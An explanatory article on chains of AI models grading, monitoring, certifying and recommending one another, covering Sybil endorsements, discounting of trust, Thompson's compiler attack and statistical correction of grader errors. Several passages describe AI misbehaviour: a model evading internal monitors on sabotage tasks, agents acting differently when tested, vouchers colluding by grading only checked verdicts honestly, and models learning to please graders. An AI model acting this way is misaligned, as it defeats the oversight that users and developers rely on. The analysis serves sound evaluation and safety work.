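# Transitive trust when AI models vouch for, grade, or certify other AI models

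## What it means for one AI model to vouch for another

AI models now routinely judge other AI models. One model marks another's answers, watches what it does on a computer, scores it during training or recommends it to a customer, and people and programs then act on the verdict without checking for themselves. When the judging model is itself trusted because of an earlier verdict, the verdicts form a chain. Transitive trust is the idea that trust can pass along such a chain, so that if X trusts Y and Y trusts Z, X has some reason to trust Z. The strength of that reason depends on what happened at each link.

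Suppose a small clinic wants an AI agent (a model that carries out tasks by operating software) to file its insurance claims. The clinic knows nobody in this market, but its assistant, model B, recommends agent C. The clinic uses B because model A, a grader at a testing company, passed it. The testing company relies on A because its staff marked a sample of the same work by hand and mostly agreed with A's verdicts. The clinic pays for C, although its staff have never looked at A and the testing company has never heard of C.

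A voucher is a model or agent that grades, monitors, supervises, certifies or recommends another, and the subject is the one it vouches for. B is both A's subject and C's voucher, so the two judgments form a chain. An anchor is a starting point that people trust on grounds other than another model's word, which here is the hand check of A's verdicts. Without it, the buyer would be relying on B's opinion of C because of A's opinion of B, with no independent grounds for trusting A.

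A trust graph has a dot for each party and an arrow from each voucher to the party it vouches for, weighted by the strength of the endorsement. The buyer's graph has a single path, from the people to A to B to C. The weight on the first arrow could be the share of sampled verdicts on which the staff agreed with A, but the arrow from B to C has no equally obvious weight.

Endorsements are also easy to forge. Suppose C's developer registers forty more agents, and each posts a glowing account of its dealings with C. B then finds forty endorsements that seem to come from forty parties. The forty agents are Sybil identities, meaning that a single party controls them while they pass for separate parties. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, describes almost exactly this case. It attributes the problem to the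 design of the reputation system, which treats the number of endorsers as a sign of trust but has no way to tell that they all lead back to one agent. The report also cites Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, where security researchers could establish only about 17,000 human principals (the people on whose behalf agents act) behind more than 1.5 million agents. One person may openly run ninety agents, so the ratio does not prove fraud, but it does show that the number of agents is a very poor estimate of the number of people.

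### Five acts of vouching

When model A vouches for B and B vouches for C, the two verdicts are different kinds of act. Vouchers differ in the evidence they have and in the consequences of their verdicts. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) makes related distinctions within one company's practice, treating fixed tests, monitoring during training and deployment, and adversarial auditing separately. For chains of vouchers, it helps to distinguish five acts: grading outputs, monitoring behaviour, supervising training, certifying fitness and recommending a counterparty.

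A grader compares a finished piece of work with a standard, and its score applies only to that piece of work. *HealthAdminBench* (2026), a test of agents on healthcare administration, uses OpenAI's GPT-5.4 to judge 521 subtasks, 30.7% of the total. To check the judge, four people assessed the work behind a sample of 60 verdicts, half passes and half fails, without seeing the verdicts. Of their 120 assessments, 112 (93.3%) agreed with the judge. This is a real example of the first link in the buyer's chain. The result is respectable evidence for the judge's reliability, but it is narrow because all 60 pieces of work came from one model, Claude Opus 4.6, in a single configuration.

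A monitor checks what an agent does, including the commands it runs, the files it opens and sometimes its written reasoning. It usually vouches for the agent by raising no alarm, which lets the agent carry on working. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a system with four automated layers (probes that read a model's internal activity, a model-based reviewer, an investigative agent and a further automated investigation) followed by human responders. This is a chain of vouching inside one company, and what the responders learn depends heavily on what the automated layers catch. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for its model GPT-6 Astra reports that in September 2026 the company extended monitoring for misaligned behaviour, meaning conduct at odds with what developers and users intend, to all outside use of Astra that involves tools. The overview also reports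 that Astra sometimes evaded the company's internal monitors on certain sabotage tasks when testers told it to. The absence of an alarm is weaker evidence of good conduct when a model has that ability.

Supervision of training has the most lasting effect on the subject, because the supervisor scores the subject's attempts and the subject learns from those scores. The supervisor is often a reward model, which developers train to score outputs and then use to train another model to produce outputs that score well. *CDRRM* (2026) proposes a way to generate rubrics, explicit lists of criteria, for reward models. It argues for them on the grounds that model judges are sensitive to the order and length of answers and give inconsistent verdicts when they assess the same thing twice. Such faults matter more in training than in grading, because a grader that cannot spot an invented billing code only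 lets it through, while a supervisor that cannot spot one rewards B for it and so teaches B to invent more.

Certification covers a whole model and an intended use. The certifier relies on test results or simulated work, and the verdict allows the model to be used on cases that nobody has yet seen. OpenAI's procedure for Astra comes close to this. The company introduced an alignment evaluation that can block internal use of a model, and it ran Astra through a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. Astra drew about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In this case, the company is responsible for the verdict. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *Intelligent AI Delegation*, propose a version in which agents certify each other. An agent that has verified another's work issues a signed credential stating what the other agent did, when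 and to what specification. These credentials form a record that later customers can consult.

A recommender may have seen none of the subject's work. B has a listing for C, other parties' reports and perhaps some credentials, and the buyer relies on B's verdict when it gives money and patient data to an agent it doesn't know. Developers are now building infrastructure for such recommendations. Reid and colleagues describe Project NANDA, an MIT effort to build a registry that includes reputation signals for agents, such as accuracy, timeliness and incident counts, compiled from the agents' reports on one another. A registry under the ERC-8004 standard is already live, and *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) examines whether its feedback can support decisions about whom to deal with.

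The buyer's chain therefore combines a grade with a recommendation. A tested whether B does its own work well (performance trust), but the buyer is relying on B to judge whether others do theirs well (referral trust).

### Three ways a chain can mislead

Suppose C turns out to be very bad at its job and the insurers reject the clinic's claims. One explanation is honest error. A passed B on work that was wrong, or B misread C's record, and nobody stood to gain by it. Honest errors appear in a random sample of verdicts at about the same rate as elsewhere, so the testing company can estimate how common they are by checking more verdicts. Adding another grader also helps, unless it makes the same mistakes as the first. Tomašev and colleagues call this danger "cognitive monoculture", a dependence on so few underlying models that failures happen together.

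A voucher colludes when it favours a subject against the interest of whoever relies on the verdict, even if the two have never agreed to this or communicated. The mildest documented form is self-preference, the tendency of model judges to favour text that they generated themselves. Judges do not always show it. *MA-Bench* (2026), a test of operational planning, had judges from two other providers regrade its material and found no self-preference beyond 0.03. Favouritism differs from honest error because it depends on who the subject is, so a sample drawn from the wrong subjects will miss it. The check in *HealthAdminBench* has this gap because GPT-5.4 was judging a Claude model, which a rival company built. The 93.3% agreement on Claude's work is not evidence of whether GPT-5.4 is more lenient towards a GPT model. Collusion would be even harder to catch if the voucher could tell which verdicts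 people were going to check, since it could grade those correctly and favour the subject in the rest.

When some identities are false, every genuine voucher may still have done its job. A graded accurately and B weighed the evidence sensibly, but the evidence was forty endorsements from C's own developer. Rechecking A's verdicts would reveal no error, because the fault lies in the trust graph, which shows forty parties where there is one. The remedy has to address identity, and Reid and colleagues suggest tying each agent to a verified principal so that readers of the endorsements can see where they come from and disregard them. In practice the categories can mix. The same report describes a party that runs a coordinated strategy through many fabricated identities, making one decision look like a market full of independent ones.

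### Why models do the vouching

Despite these hazards, people use models as judges, mostly to save money and time. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) notes, in a study of an AI dental hygiene coach, that model judges are cheaper and faster than human graders. *Meta-Judging with Large Language Models* (2026) attributes their spread to the cost of human evaluation and the difficulty of scaling it up. Few companies could pay people to read through 54,000 coding tasks every time a new model is ready.

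Sometimes AI agents act too fast for people to check their work, however much money is available to pay for it. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (*Virtual Agent Economies*, 2025) expect agents to trade with one another so fast that real-time human oversight will often be impossible. They compare this to high-frequency trading, where algorithms respond to the market in fractions of a second.

People are not always better judges than models. *Designing Reliable LLM-as-a-Judge Measurement Systems for Multi-Turn Business Agents* (2026) compares model and human verdicts on whether a business agent had completed its task, checking them against independently reviewed human labels. For one agent, the model judge alone was right 75.6% of the time, human reviewers alone 67.9%, and the two combined 82.1%. When the human reviewers called a task complete, they were right only 51.3% of the time, against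 66.7% for the judge, but the judge missed many more of the tasks that really were complete. The study has no significance tests, so the ranking is tentative, but the results suggest that a quick human check can't be assumed to be reliable.

The remaining reason is that people cannot check some of the work. Model grading is now standard where no reference answers exist, according to *MA-Bench*. In their later paper on delegation, Tomašev and colleagues point out that long reasoning traces overload human reviewers, and that nobody can reasonably expect a user to audit an agent several subcontracts away. They propose that each agent monitor the one it hired and send a signed report up the chain. The agent at the top then checks how well its immediate contractor monitors others, ideally with help from a trusted third party that has certified the contractor's methods.

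When the obstacle is cost or speed, people can judge a sample of the answers and infer the quality of the rest. If they cannot tell a good answer from a bad one, a larger sample does not help, and the chain needs an anchor other than their own judgment.

The best figures on how common this is come from research papers. *What Are We Measuring in NLG?* (Yang, Feldhus and colleagues, 2026) analysed 3,334 papers on text generation from four major conferences. Fewer than 1% used a language model as a judge before 2023. By 2025, 46% did, compared with 43% that used human evaluation. Only 16% of the 2025 papers checked a model judge against people. To produce these counts, three models read each paper and voted, a fourth verified the result, and researchers annotated 110 of the papers by hand. The final machine verdict on whether a paper used a model judge matched the researchers' 95% of the time,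 so the 46% figure seems reliable enough. *A Tale of Two Error Categories* (2026), a narrower survey of work on measuring uncertainty in generated text, finds that 91% of papers left decisions about correctness to an automated judge, most often a language model. Of those papers, 23% validated the judge against human judgments.

Companies that run agents commercially appear to be more careful than researchers, though the evidence is limited. In the survey for *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025), 52% of 31 respondents used a model judge to evaluate their deployed agents and 74% used human checks, with considerable overlap. In the paper's case studies, every team that used a model judge also used human review. Some had the judge score its confidence in each response, sent low-confidence cases to experts, and had people check a random sample of the rest.

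## Whether trust passes from one link to the next

A relation is transitive when it always passes along a chain, as "taller than" does. Trust is not transitive in that sense. If A trusts B, treating trust as transitive would let B add to the parties A trusts without A's consent, and sometimes without A's knowledge. Christianson and Harbison (1997), in *Why isn't trust transitive?*, called this "unintensional transitivity" and argued that there is no need to accept it. Christianson (2013), in *Living in an Impossible World*, gives the example of Alice, who trusts Bob but believes that Rob is an attacker. If trust passed along automatically, Bob's decision to trust Rob would commit Alice to trusting Rob as well.

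Reliance, by contrast, passes along automatically. The clinic relies on model A, which it has never examined, because it could lose money if A's verdict on B was wrong. Christianson distinguishes reliance from trust because someone who relies on another party may be able to check the result. In his example, Bob issues a security certificate for Alice's software based on tests that Carol ran. The tests are public, so Alice can rerun them without trusting Carol or even knowing that Carol was involved. She needs trust only when she can't check the result, as most people can't when they hire an AI agent on another's recommendation.

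### What the inference leaves out

To get from "A trusts B" and "B trusts C" to "A may trust C", one needs at least five further premises:

- B is a good judge of others, as well as a good performer.
- B's evidence about C concerns the kind of work that A wants done.
- B reports its opinion honestly.
- B's evidence is still current.
- B's evidence did not come from A in the first place.

*Trust Is in the Eye of the Beholder* (DeFigueiredo, Barr and Wu, 2008) uses cooking to show why performance trust and referral trust can differ. One trust graph is based on people's experience of eating each other's food, and another shows how far they trust each other as food critics. Someone can do well in one and badly in the other. Longer chains need further graphs, because somebody has to judge the critics. In the clinic's chain, A would have to be a good judge of judges, but A has graded only B's own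 work.

Suppose model B writes excellent patches but reviews code badly, approving all sound patches and 80% of faulty ones. If 30% of C's patches are faulty, about 26% of those B approves will be faulty, so B's approval lowers the risk only slightly. A could not predict this from B's record as a coder.

Even a good judge may have evidence that doesn't apply to someone else's case. Christianson imagines that Bob recommends Carol's garage to Alice because it has always served him well. Carol is attracted to Bob and has been giving him special treatment, so Alice gets a worse deal. Bob described his own experience accurately and honestly, but it was a poor guide to how Carol would treat Alice. An AI agent that worked more carefully for large customers, or for anyone who seemed to be testing it, would similarly mislead a person or model that honestly vouched for it.

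The stakes can differ as well. DeFigueiredo and colleagues define trust as the most that one party is willing to risk on another, measured in utility (roughly, how much the outcome matters to whoever bears it). They conclude that the problem of transitive trust reduces to comparing one person's utility with another's. The clinic can't decide whether to risk its patients' records on C just from knowing that B would risk $1,000. But this problem arises only if B reports how much it would risk. The clinic can instead ask B how likely C is to do the job properly, and weigh that probability against its own possible losses.

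Someone who vouches for others can be honest but gullible. DeFigueiredo and colleagues give the example of an honest friend who is too naive to judge whether others are honest. A model that treats C's product description as fact and repeats it to customers is in the same position. Its recommendation is honest but adds nothing to what C's developer wrote.

Christianson therefore splits trust into honesty and competence. A trusts B's honesty if, when B says something, A concludes that B believes it. A trusts B's competence if, when B believes something, A believes it too. He then sets out a tempting but suspect proof that trust is transitive. Suppose B trusts C, and C tells A that X is true. If B knew what C had said, B would believe X. A trusts B's competence, so A should believe X too. The proof never uses B's honesty, so it would work just as well if B were a liar, which suggests that it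 is flawed.

In his counterexample, Carol holds the back-up copy of Bob's key and is about to lose power while Bob is offline. She asks Alice to tell Bob that his key is a certain number. Bob knows this message means that Carol has destroyed the key, but Alice takes it literally and is deceived, although Bob has said nothing to anyone. The proof's error was to assume that C's words would mean the same to B as they do to A. So A needs B's actual verdict on the matter at hand, and can't infer it from B's general trust in C.

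A verdict can also become outdated. Suppose B certifies C in March, and in June C's developer replaces the underlying model without changing the name. B was honest and competent, but its evidence is about the old model. B can limit the damage by naming the exact version it tested and putting an expiry date on the certificate. This helps less if customers use C over the internet and cannot tell which version is answering them.

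Finally, two vouchers may each rely on the other. Suppose A has seen C do eight jobs well and reports this to B. B has never dealt with C but repeats the report to A. A treats the report as new evidence and credits C with sixteen jobs, although C has done only eight. *Trust Revision for Conflicting Sources* (Jøsang, Ivanovska and Muller, 2015) compares such cases to a jury, whose verdict does not become more certain when more jurors agree, because they all heard the same evidence. To avoid counting twice, A needs information about where B's opinion came from.

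### Discounting trust along a chain

In practice the premises hold only approximately, and a common response is to let trust pass but weaken it at every link. The simplest way is to multiply the probabilities along the chain. Suppose the testing company's staff think there is a 0.9 chance that A is a reliable judge, A gives B the same chance, and B gives C a 0.9 chance of doing the job properly. The product for C is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.729. This method assumes that the links fail independently of each other. If the product is read as the probability that C will do well, the method also assumes that C will fail if either A or B is unreliable, which is too pessimistic because a poor judge will sometimes recommend a good agent.

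Subjective logic, a formal system for reasoning with uncertain opinions, avoids the second assumption by separating evidence against C from a lack of evidence. An opinion about C consists of belief *b*, disbelief *d* and uncertainty *u*, which add up to 1, together with a base rate *a*, the probability that one would assign before seeing any evidence. The overall probability is

P = *b* + *a* × *u*.

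By the usual convention, eight good jobs and no bad ones give *b* = 0.8, *d* = 0 and *u* = 0.2. With a base rate of 0.5, P is 0.9.

To derive A's opinion of C from B's, Jøsang and colleagues multiply B's belief and disbelief by P(B), the overall probability in A's opinion of B as a source. Everything left over becomes uncertainty:

*b*′ = P(B) × *b*, *d*′ = P(B) × *d*, *u*′ = 1 − P(B) × (*b* + *d*).

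The base rate for C stays the same. A's doubts about B make A less sure about C but don't count as evidence against C. In the worked example, A's trust in B, written P(B), is 0.5, and B's opinion of C has belief 0.45, disbelief 0.35 and uncertainty 0.20. A's resulting opinion of C has belief 0.225, disbelief 0.175 and uncertainty 0.60.

The table applies the rule to the three-link chain, with *b* = 0.8, *u* = 0.2 and *a* = 0.5 at every link, starting from B's opinion of C and working back. It also includes an older version, which multiplies by A's belief in B and ignores the base rate for B.

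| Rule | Belief in C | Uncertainty about C | Probability that C does the job properly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product rule | – | – | 0.729 |
| Subjective logic, multiplying by P | 0.648 | 0.352 | 0.824 |
| Subjective logic, multiplying by belief (older) | 0.512 | 0.488 | 0.756 |

The rules diverge further as the chain grows. With ten links of the same quality, the product rule gives 0.35 and the newer subjective-logic rule gives about 0.65, more than half of which comes from the base rate. As more links are added, the product rule's result approaches zero, as if C were certain to fail, while the subjective-logic result approaches 0.5, which the clinic would have assumed with no recommendation. The subjective-logic result is more sensible, because a long chain of imperfect recommendations is not evidence that C is bad.

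However, the base rate can do harm. Suppose the clinic knows nothing about B except that 99% of the assistants on the market are reliable. Its opinion of B is pure uncertainty, but P is 0.99. If B is completely sure of C, the newer rule gives the clinic a belief of 0.99 in C, even though nobody has checked B. The older rule gives a belief of zero, which is safer but wasteful if the market is reliable.

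None of these rules supplies a missing premise. If A's 0.9 for B describes B's own paperwork, multiplying it still produces a number, but that number means very little. Likewise, counting the same eight jobs twice raises belief in C from 0.80 to 0.89. Scores that combine many paths through a trust graph, such as maximum flow, depend on the same link weights. Jøsang and colleagues acknowledge that no benchmark exists for validating models of discounting, and they call the value of long chains debatable. I would read the decimals in the table as a comparison of assumptions, because no one has shown that any of the three rules predicts how often a recommended agent succeeds.

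### A flaw that the checking tool passes on

Discounting helps only if somebody can see that a link is weak. *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (Thompson, 1984) describes a case in which every available check would find nothing wrong. The case involves a compiler, a program that translates human-readable source code into an executable that a computer can run. The compiler for the C programming language is itself written in C, so an older version has to translate each new one.

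This allows information to survive in the executable after it is removed from the source. Thompson's harmless example is a new symbol for the vertical tab character, whose numerical code is 11. A programmer writes 11 into the compiler's source once, compiles it and installs the result. The programmer can then replace the 11 in the source with the new symbol, and later compilers will still translate the symbol correctly.

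Thompson hid an attack in the same way. He altered the compiler to add a secret password to the Unix login program, which would let him log in as any user. A second alteration made the compiler insert both alterations whenever it compiled its own source. He could then compile this version, install it and delete the alterations from the source. The source would look clean, but recompiling it with the installed compiler would reproduce the attack. Even examining the executable might not help, because according to *Countering "Trusting Trust"*, a post on Bruce Schneier's security blog, Thompson's compiler also rigged the disassembler, the tool that makes executables readable. Thompson concluded that "you can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself."

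That conclusion is too pessimistic, because a check can work if it starts from somewhere else. Wheeler, in *David A. Wheeler’s Page on Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, develops a method that Henry Spencer first suggested. It requires a second compiler that can handle the suspect compiler's source. For a compiler that was built from its own source by an earlier copy of itself, the steps are:

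1. Translate the suspect compiler's source with the second compiler. This produces a new compiler, which should behave as the source dictates, even though its executable will look different from the suspect's.
2. Translate the same source again, using the new compiler.
3. Compare the result with the suspect executable, bit by bit.

If the suspect is clean, it and the new compiler follow the same source, so they should translate the same input into identical files. If the suspect contains Thompson's attack, the files will differ unless the second compiler inserts the same attack. The method works only if the suspect's source describes a compiler that always gives the same output for the same input. The second compiler can be slow or even malicious, as long as its faults do not affect this test. An attacker would have to corrupt both compilers, and the defender can choose the second one after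 the attack.

A pass shows that the executable matches its source, but people still have to read the source to see whether it is harmless. The result also depends on how different the two compilers are. Wheeler reports that developers of GNU Mes, a small compiler for building other software from scratch, got identical files on three operating systems. He thinks this adds only limited confidence, because all three used versions of the same compiler, GCC, and many of the same components.

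The AI counterpart of Thompson's compiler would be a model that helped train its successor and also did all the checking. A second, unrelated model could help here too, but Wheeler's comparison does not carry over easily. Two training runs rarely produce identical models, and a trained model has no readable source code that specifies what it will do. The second model's assessment is therefore much weaker evidence than a bit-for-bit match.

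### Trust with limits

A should not ignore B's opinion of C. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust* points out that without trust we would know very little, since nobody can personally verify everything they need to know. *Normative trust as an equivalence relation* suggests that trust is transitive when it functions as it ought to. *The Topology of Communities of Trust* finds that few communities live up to this ideal, and that those that do tend to be small, with between three and fifteen members, which makes them very different from an open market of AI agents.

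Outside such groups, people limit the trust they pass on. Christianson quotes a list from Schneier, who would trust one person to return $10 but not $10,000, a taxi driver while his licence is on display, and a stranger if a friend vouches for him. Each example has a scope or a condition, and the trust ends when the condition fails.

Limiting the amount at risk also lets trust grow with experience. DeFigueiredo and colleagues describe a buyer who can get shoes for $100 at a local shop or for $70 from an unknown seller on eBay. After three successful purchases from the seller, he has saved $90, so if the seller takes his $70 the fourth time and sends nothing, he is still $20 ahead. The clinic could likewise start C on a few small claims. This approach suits cases where the possible loss is limited, which may not be true of a leak of patient data.

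Transitive trust can be immune to manipulation by outsiders. DeFigueiredo and colleagues prove this for a rule under which A trusts anyone it can reach through a chain of sufficiently strong endorsements. Parties that A does not trust cannot change the result, because no such chain leads to them and so their endorsements never count. But the rule assumes that agents that perform well also judge others well, so a single trusted but gullible agent can let in any number of bad ones.

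Liability gives parties who vouch for others a reason to be careful. Christianson mentions a scheme called Trust*, in which parties underwrite each other, and describes it as genuinely transitive. If B has to compensate A for C's failures, A can rely on B's promise to pay and doesn't need to assess C.

Withdrawing trust is harder, because the withdrawal has to pass down the same chain as the endorsement. If the testing company discovers that A has been passing bad work, the clinic should reconsider B, and therefore C. It can do so only if each party that vouches for another has recorded whose endorsement it relied on and tells its customers when that endorsement no longer holds. Christianson notes that parties often want to keep such information private, for commercial and other reasons. If B keeps it private, the clinic may go on paying C long after the testing company has stopped using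 A.

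## How a single grader's mistakes enter a verdict

The clinic's chain begins with model A grading B's work and giving it a pass. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) ran this kind of grading exercise on questions with an answer key, so we can trace a grader's mistakes into the final score.

### From an answer to a score

Two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, answered multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Pro, a broad test of academic knowledge, writing out their reasoning before choosing an answer. Fiedler removed the final answer letter and gave the rest to a grader, with a prompt that presented the text as a student's work. The rubric's only criterion was whether the reasoning led to the correct answer. The grader worked through the problem and then returned a verdict of yes or no. The aggregate score was the share of yes verdicts. Fiedler then compared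 the verdicts with the answer key, which took the place of human labels.

When Mistral Large graded answers to biology questions, it gave Qwen 2.5 a score of 82.6% and Gemma 3 a score of 69.9%, putting Qwen almost 13 points ahead. Gemma was actually the better model, with a true accuracy of 76.6% compared with Qwen's 71.8%.

Some of this error may come from the rubric. A model that reasons badly but guesses the right letter fails under the rubric, even though its answer matches the answer key. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) describes problems with two other designs, scoring one answer at a time and asking which of two is better. Single scores can miss small differences and may shift when the grader changes, while the number of possible pairs grows with the square of the number of models. Someone also has to weight the criteria in a longer rubric. Karp, Kubaszewska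 and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam*, took their weights from the official marking scheme for Poland's public procurement tribunal, which gives 60 of 100 points to legal provisions and factual analysis and one point to general style.

Two rates describe the mistakes in a pass-or-fail verdict. The true-pass rate, or sensitivity, is the share of right answers that the grader passes. The false-pass rate is the share of wrong answers that it passes, and specificity is one minus that rate. On Gemma 3's biology answers, Mistral Large had a true-pass rate of 74.6% and a false-pass rate of 65.2%, so a pass from it meant very little. If a subject's true accuracy is θ, its expected score is

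observed pass rate = θ × sensitivity + (1 − θ) × (1 − specificity).

Passing wrong answers raises a score and failing right ones lowers it, so the score can be right by accident. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes a grader that fails 10% of right answers and passes 30% of wrong ones. It overrates any subject whose accuracy is below 75% and underrates any subject above that. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), a grader checked whether recommended titles were in a catalogue. It accepted 8 titles that were missing from the catalogue and rejected 16 that were in it, but these 24 mistakes moved the overall rate by only four points. That is accurate enough for someone who needs only the overall rate, but any single verdict could still be wrong.

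### When few candidates are fit

Suppose the testing company examines 100 agents, of which 5 are fit for the clinic's work. Its grader passes all 5, along with 10% of the 95 unfit agents, which is 9.5 on average. About two thirds of the 14.5 agents that pass are therefore unfit. The grader judged more than 90% of the agents correctly, but a clinic that picks at random from the approved list will probably get an unfit one.

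If 50 of the 100 had been fit, the same grader would have passed 50 fit agents and 5 unfit ones, and only 9% of the approved list would be bad. The reliability of a pass therefore depends on the pool as well as the grader. A hand check showing that 91% of passes were deserved in a strong pool is little evidence about the passes in a weak one.

Selection makes this worse. Suppose B gets a certain kind of claim right on 5% of attempts, and its developer lets it retry until the grader passes something. Every claim eventually passes, so the logged success rate is 100%, but if the attempts are independent, about two thirds of the accepted claims are wrong.

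The false passes are also unlikely to be a random sample of the bad work. Suppose 10 of the 95 unfit agents write long, confident reports, and the grader passes 8 of those 10 but only 1.5, on average, of the other 85. Its overall false-pass rate is still 10%, but the confident reporters' share rises from a tenth of the original pool to 55% of the agents that pass. Graders do pass some outputs that don't deserve it, and *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) found many kinds of bias even in strong graders.

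*Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026) lists training rewards and filtering synthetic data among the ways developers now use graders' verdicts. If a developer trained a model on the approved reports in this example, most of the training examples would be bad work, and more than half would share the confident style. Over repeated rounds, the model may learn to write for the grader's approval.

### Correcting the score

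If the testing company knows the grader's two error rates, it can work backwards from the observed pass rate to the true one. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published the formula in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test:

true rate = (observed pass rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

Suppose a grader with a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.85 passes 60% of B's answers. The corrected rate is (0.60 + 0.85 − 1) / (0.95 + 0.85 − 1) = 0.45 / 0.80, or about 0.56. To check this, take 1,000 answers of which about 562 are right. The grader passes 534 of the right answers and 66 of the 438 wrong ones, for a total of 600, or 60%.

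The correction applies to the rate only. It doesn't reveal which 66 of the 600 passes are false.

The company has to estimate the error rates from a calibration set, a sample of answers that both people and the grader have marked. With 100 right and 100 wrong answers in that set, and a very large number of grader verdicts, the interval formula that Lee and colleagues recommend puts B's true rate between about 0.51 and 0.61. If people marked 200 random answers without using the grader, the interval would be only a little wider, from about 0.49 to 0.63.

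The formula's denominator, Youden's *J*, is the true-pass rate minus the false-pass rate. When *J* is small, dividing by it magnifies errors in the estimates. If *J* is 0.1, a two-point error in the observed pass rate becomes a twenty-point error in the corrected rate. Too few labels can also make the correction useless. The study of recommended titles had only three examples outside the catalogue for one of its datasets, and three of the four corrected rates were below zero.

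The method is practical with a good grader and enough labels. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used it in a study of reviews of scientific papers, where a model judged whether pairs of items from different reviewers were similar. The model recognised 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones, and the researchers applied the correction to its verdicts on 65,704 pairs. One limitation they list is that the correction assumes the same error rates across all those pairs.

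### When error rates depend on the subject

That assumption is the method's main weakness. Suppose the testing company measures its grader's error rates on B's answers and then uses them to correct the score of another agent, D. The two agents are equally accurate, but D's wrong answers are more plausible, and the grader passes 30% of them instead of 15%. D's observed pass rate is 67%, and the correction turns that into 64%, when the truth is 56%. In general, if the company borrows error rates from B to correct D's score, the resulting bias is

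[θ × (difference in sensitivity) − (1 − θ) × (difference in specificity)] / *J*,

where θ is D's true accuracy, each difference is D's value minus B's, and *J* is the value measured on B.

Fiedler tested this by correcting both models' scores with error rates measured on Qwen 2.5 alone, as a company might if it had already paid for labels on an older model. The table shows Gemma 3's estimated lead over Qwen 2.5 in percentage points, with Mistral Large as the grader and 95% intervals in brackets.

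| Method | Biology | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| True difference | +4.8 | +0.3 |
| Raw scores | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) | −4.6 (−7.8 to −1.6) |
| Rogan–Gladen, Qwen's error rates for both | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) | −8.9 (−15.6 to −3.0) |
| Rogan–Gladen, separate error rates | −0.2 (−63.5 to +52.8) | −3.7 (−17.6 to +8.1) |
| Prediction-powered inference | +14.9 (+5.9 to +23.7) | −0.9 (−8.4 to +5.9) |

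In biology, the grader passed 98.8% of Qwen's correct answers but only 74.6% of Gemma's. The shared correction treated many of Gemma's wrongly rejected answers as real failures, and the small *J* magnified the error. The corrected result was further from the truth than the raw one, and its interval gave no sign of the problem. The mathematics result is perhaps more worrying, because the grader's *J* did not differ clearly between the two models, yet the shared correction still gave the wrong model a confident lead.

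The last row uses prediction-powered inference, which needs human labels for each subject. This method takes the grader's average score over many answers and adjusts it by the average gap between human and grader scores on a random sample of the same subject's work. If the grader passes 60% of B's answers overall, and humans pass four percentage points fewer than the grader does in the sample, the estimate is 56%. Fiedler used a tuned version that gives the grader less weight when its verdicts carry little information. In biology, this version got the direction right but greatly overestimated the lead, probably because the grader was so poor that the estimate relied mostly on a small set of human labels.

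In *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove that prediction-powered inference has a smaller variance than the Rogan–Gladen estimate in large samples. Their proof assumes that the labelled answers are a random sample of the answers being assessed. Lee and colleagues point out that companies often collect labels in advance, from a set with a different share of right answers. Prediction-powered inference is then biased, while Rogan–Gladen still works if the grader's error rates are the same on both sets. When the model being graded is new, I think labelling a fresh random sample of its answers is safer, because the company can control how it draws the sample but not how the grader performs on an unfamiliar model.

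*When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) shows that if a grader only compares answers, its verdicts cannot separate the quality of an answer from the grader's bias toward certain styles of presentation. More verdicts from the grader therefore cannot replace trusted labels, a few of which can test whether an assumption about that bias holds.

### How many human labels a grader can save

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, prove a limit on how far a grader can reduce the number of human labels needed to evaluate a new subject. If the grader's verdicts are right no more often than the subject's answers are, no unbiased method that relies on a random sample of human labels can cut the number needed by more than half, even with unlimited verdicts from the grader. An evaluation that needed 1,000 human labels without the grader would still need at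 least 500 with it.

The proof first shows that a grader can increase the effective number of labels by a factor of at most 1 / (1 − ρ²), where ρ is the correlation between the grader's verdicts and the truth. Dorner and colleagues then show that ρ² cannot exceed one half when the grader is no more accurate than the subject, so the factor is at most two.

Suppose B gets 90 answers out of 100 right, and the grader gets 10 of its 100 verdicts wrong. At best, the grader catches all 10 of B's mistakes and wrongly fails 10 good answers. Half of its 20 fails are then false, but people have to check a sample to learn that. Here ρ² is 4/9 and the factor is 1.8, so the number of labels needed falls from 1,000 to about 556.

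A grader that agrees with the truth 90% of the time can still score a model 10 points too high or too low. Two models' scores could be off in opposite directions, so without further assumptions they only settle the ranking if the true gap is more than 20 points. Dorner and colleagues describe a case in which the ranking reverses completely. A weak grader marks models on yes-or-no questions against its own answers, and every model correctly answers all the questions the grader gets right. The better a model is, the more questions it also answers correctly where the grader is wrong, and the grader marks each of those answers as an error.

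In the paper's experiments on MMLU, an older test of knowledge, and MT-Bench, a test of chatbot replies, the factor stayed below two in almost every case. The clear exception was when leading models graded a much weaker one, Llama 2 7B. Those models are now old, but the theorem concerns the grader's accuracy relative to that of the model it grades, so improving both does not remove the limit.

A better grader raises the limit, from two to eight if it makes a quarter as many mistakes as the subject. A grader can be this much better when checking a piece of work is much easier than producing it, or when a company has enough data to train a specialised grader. Reusing one subject's error rates for another also seems to avoid the limit, since the second subject needs no new labels, but it assumes that the rates carry over, which they did not in Fiedler's biology test.

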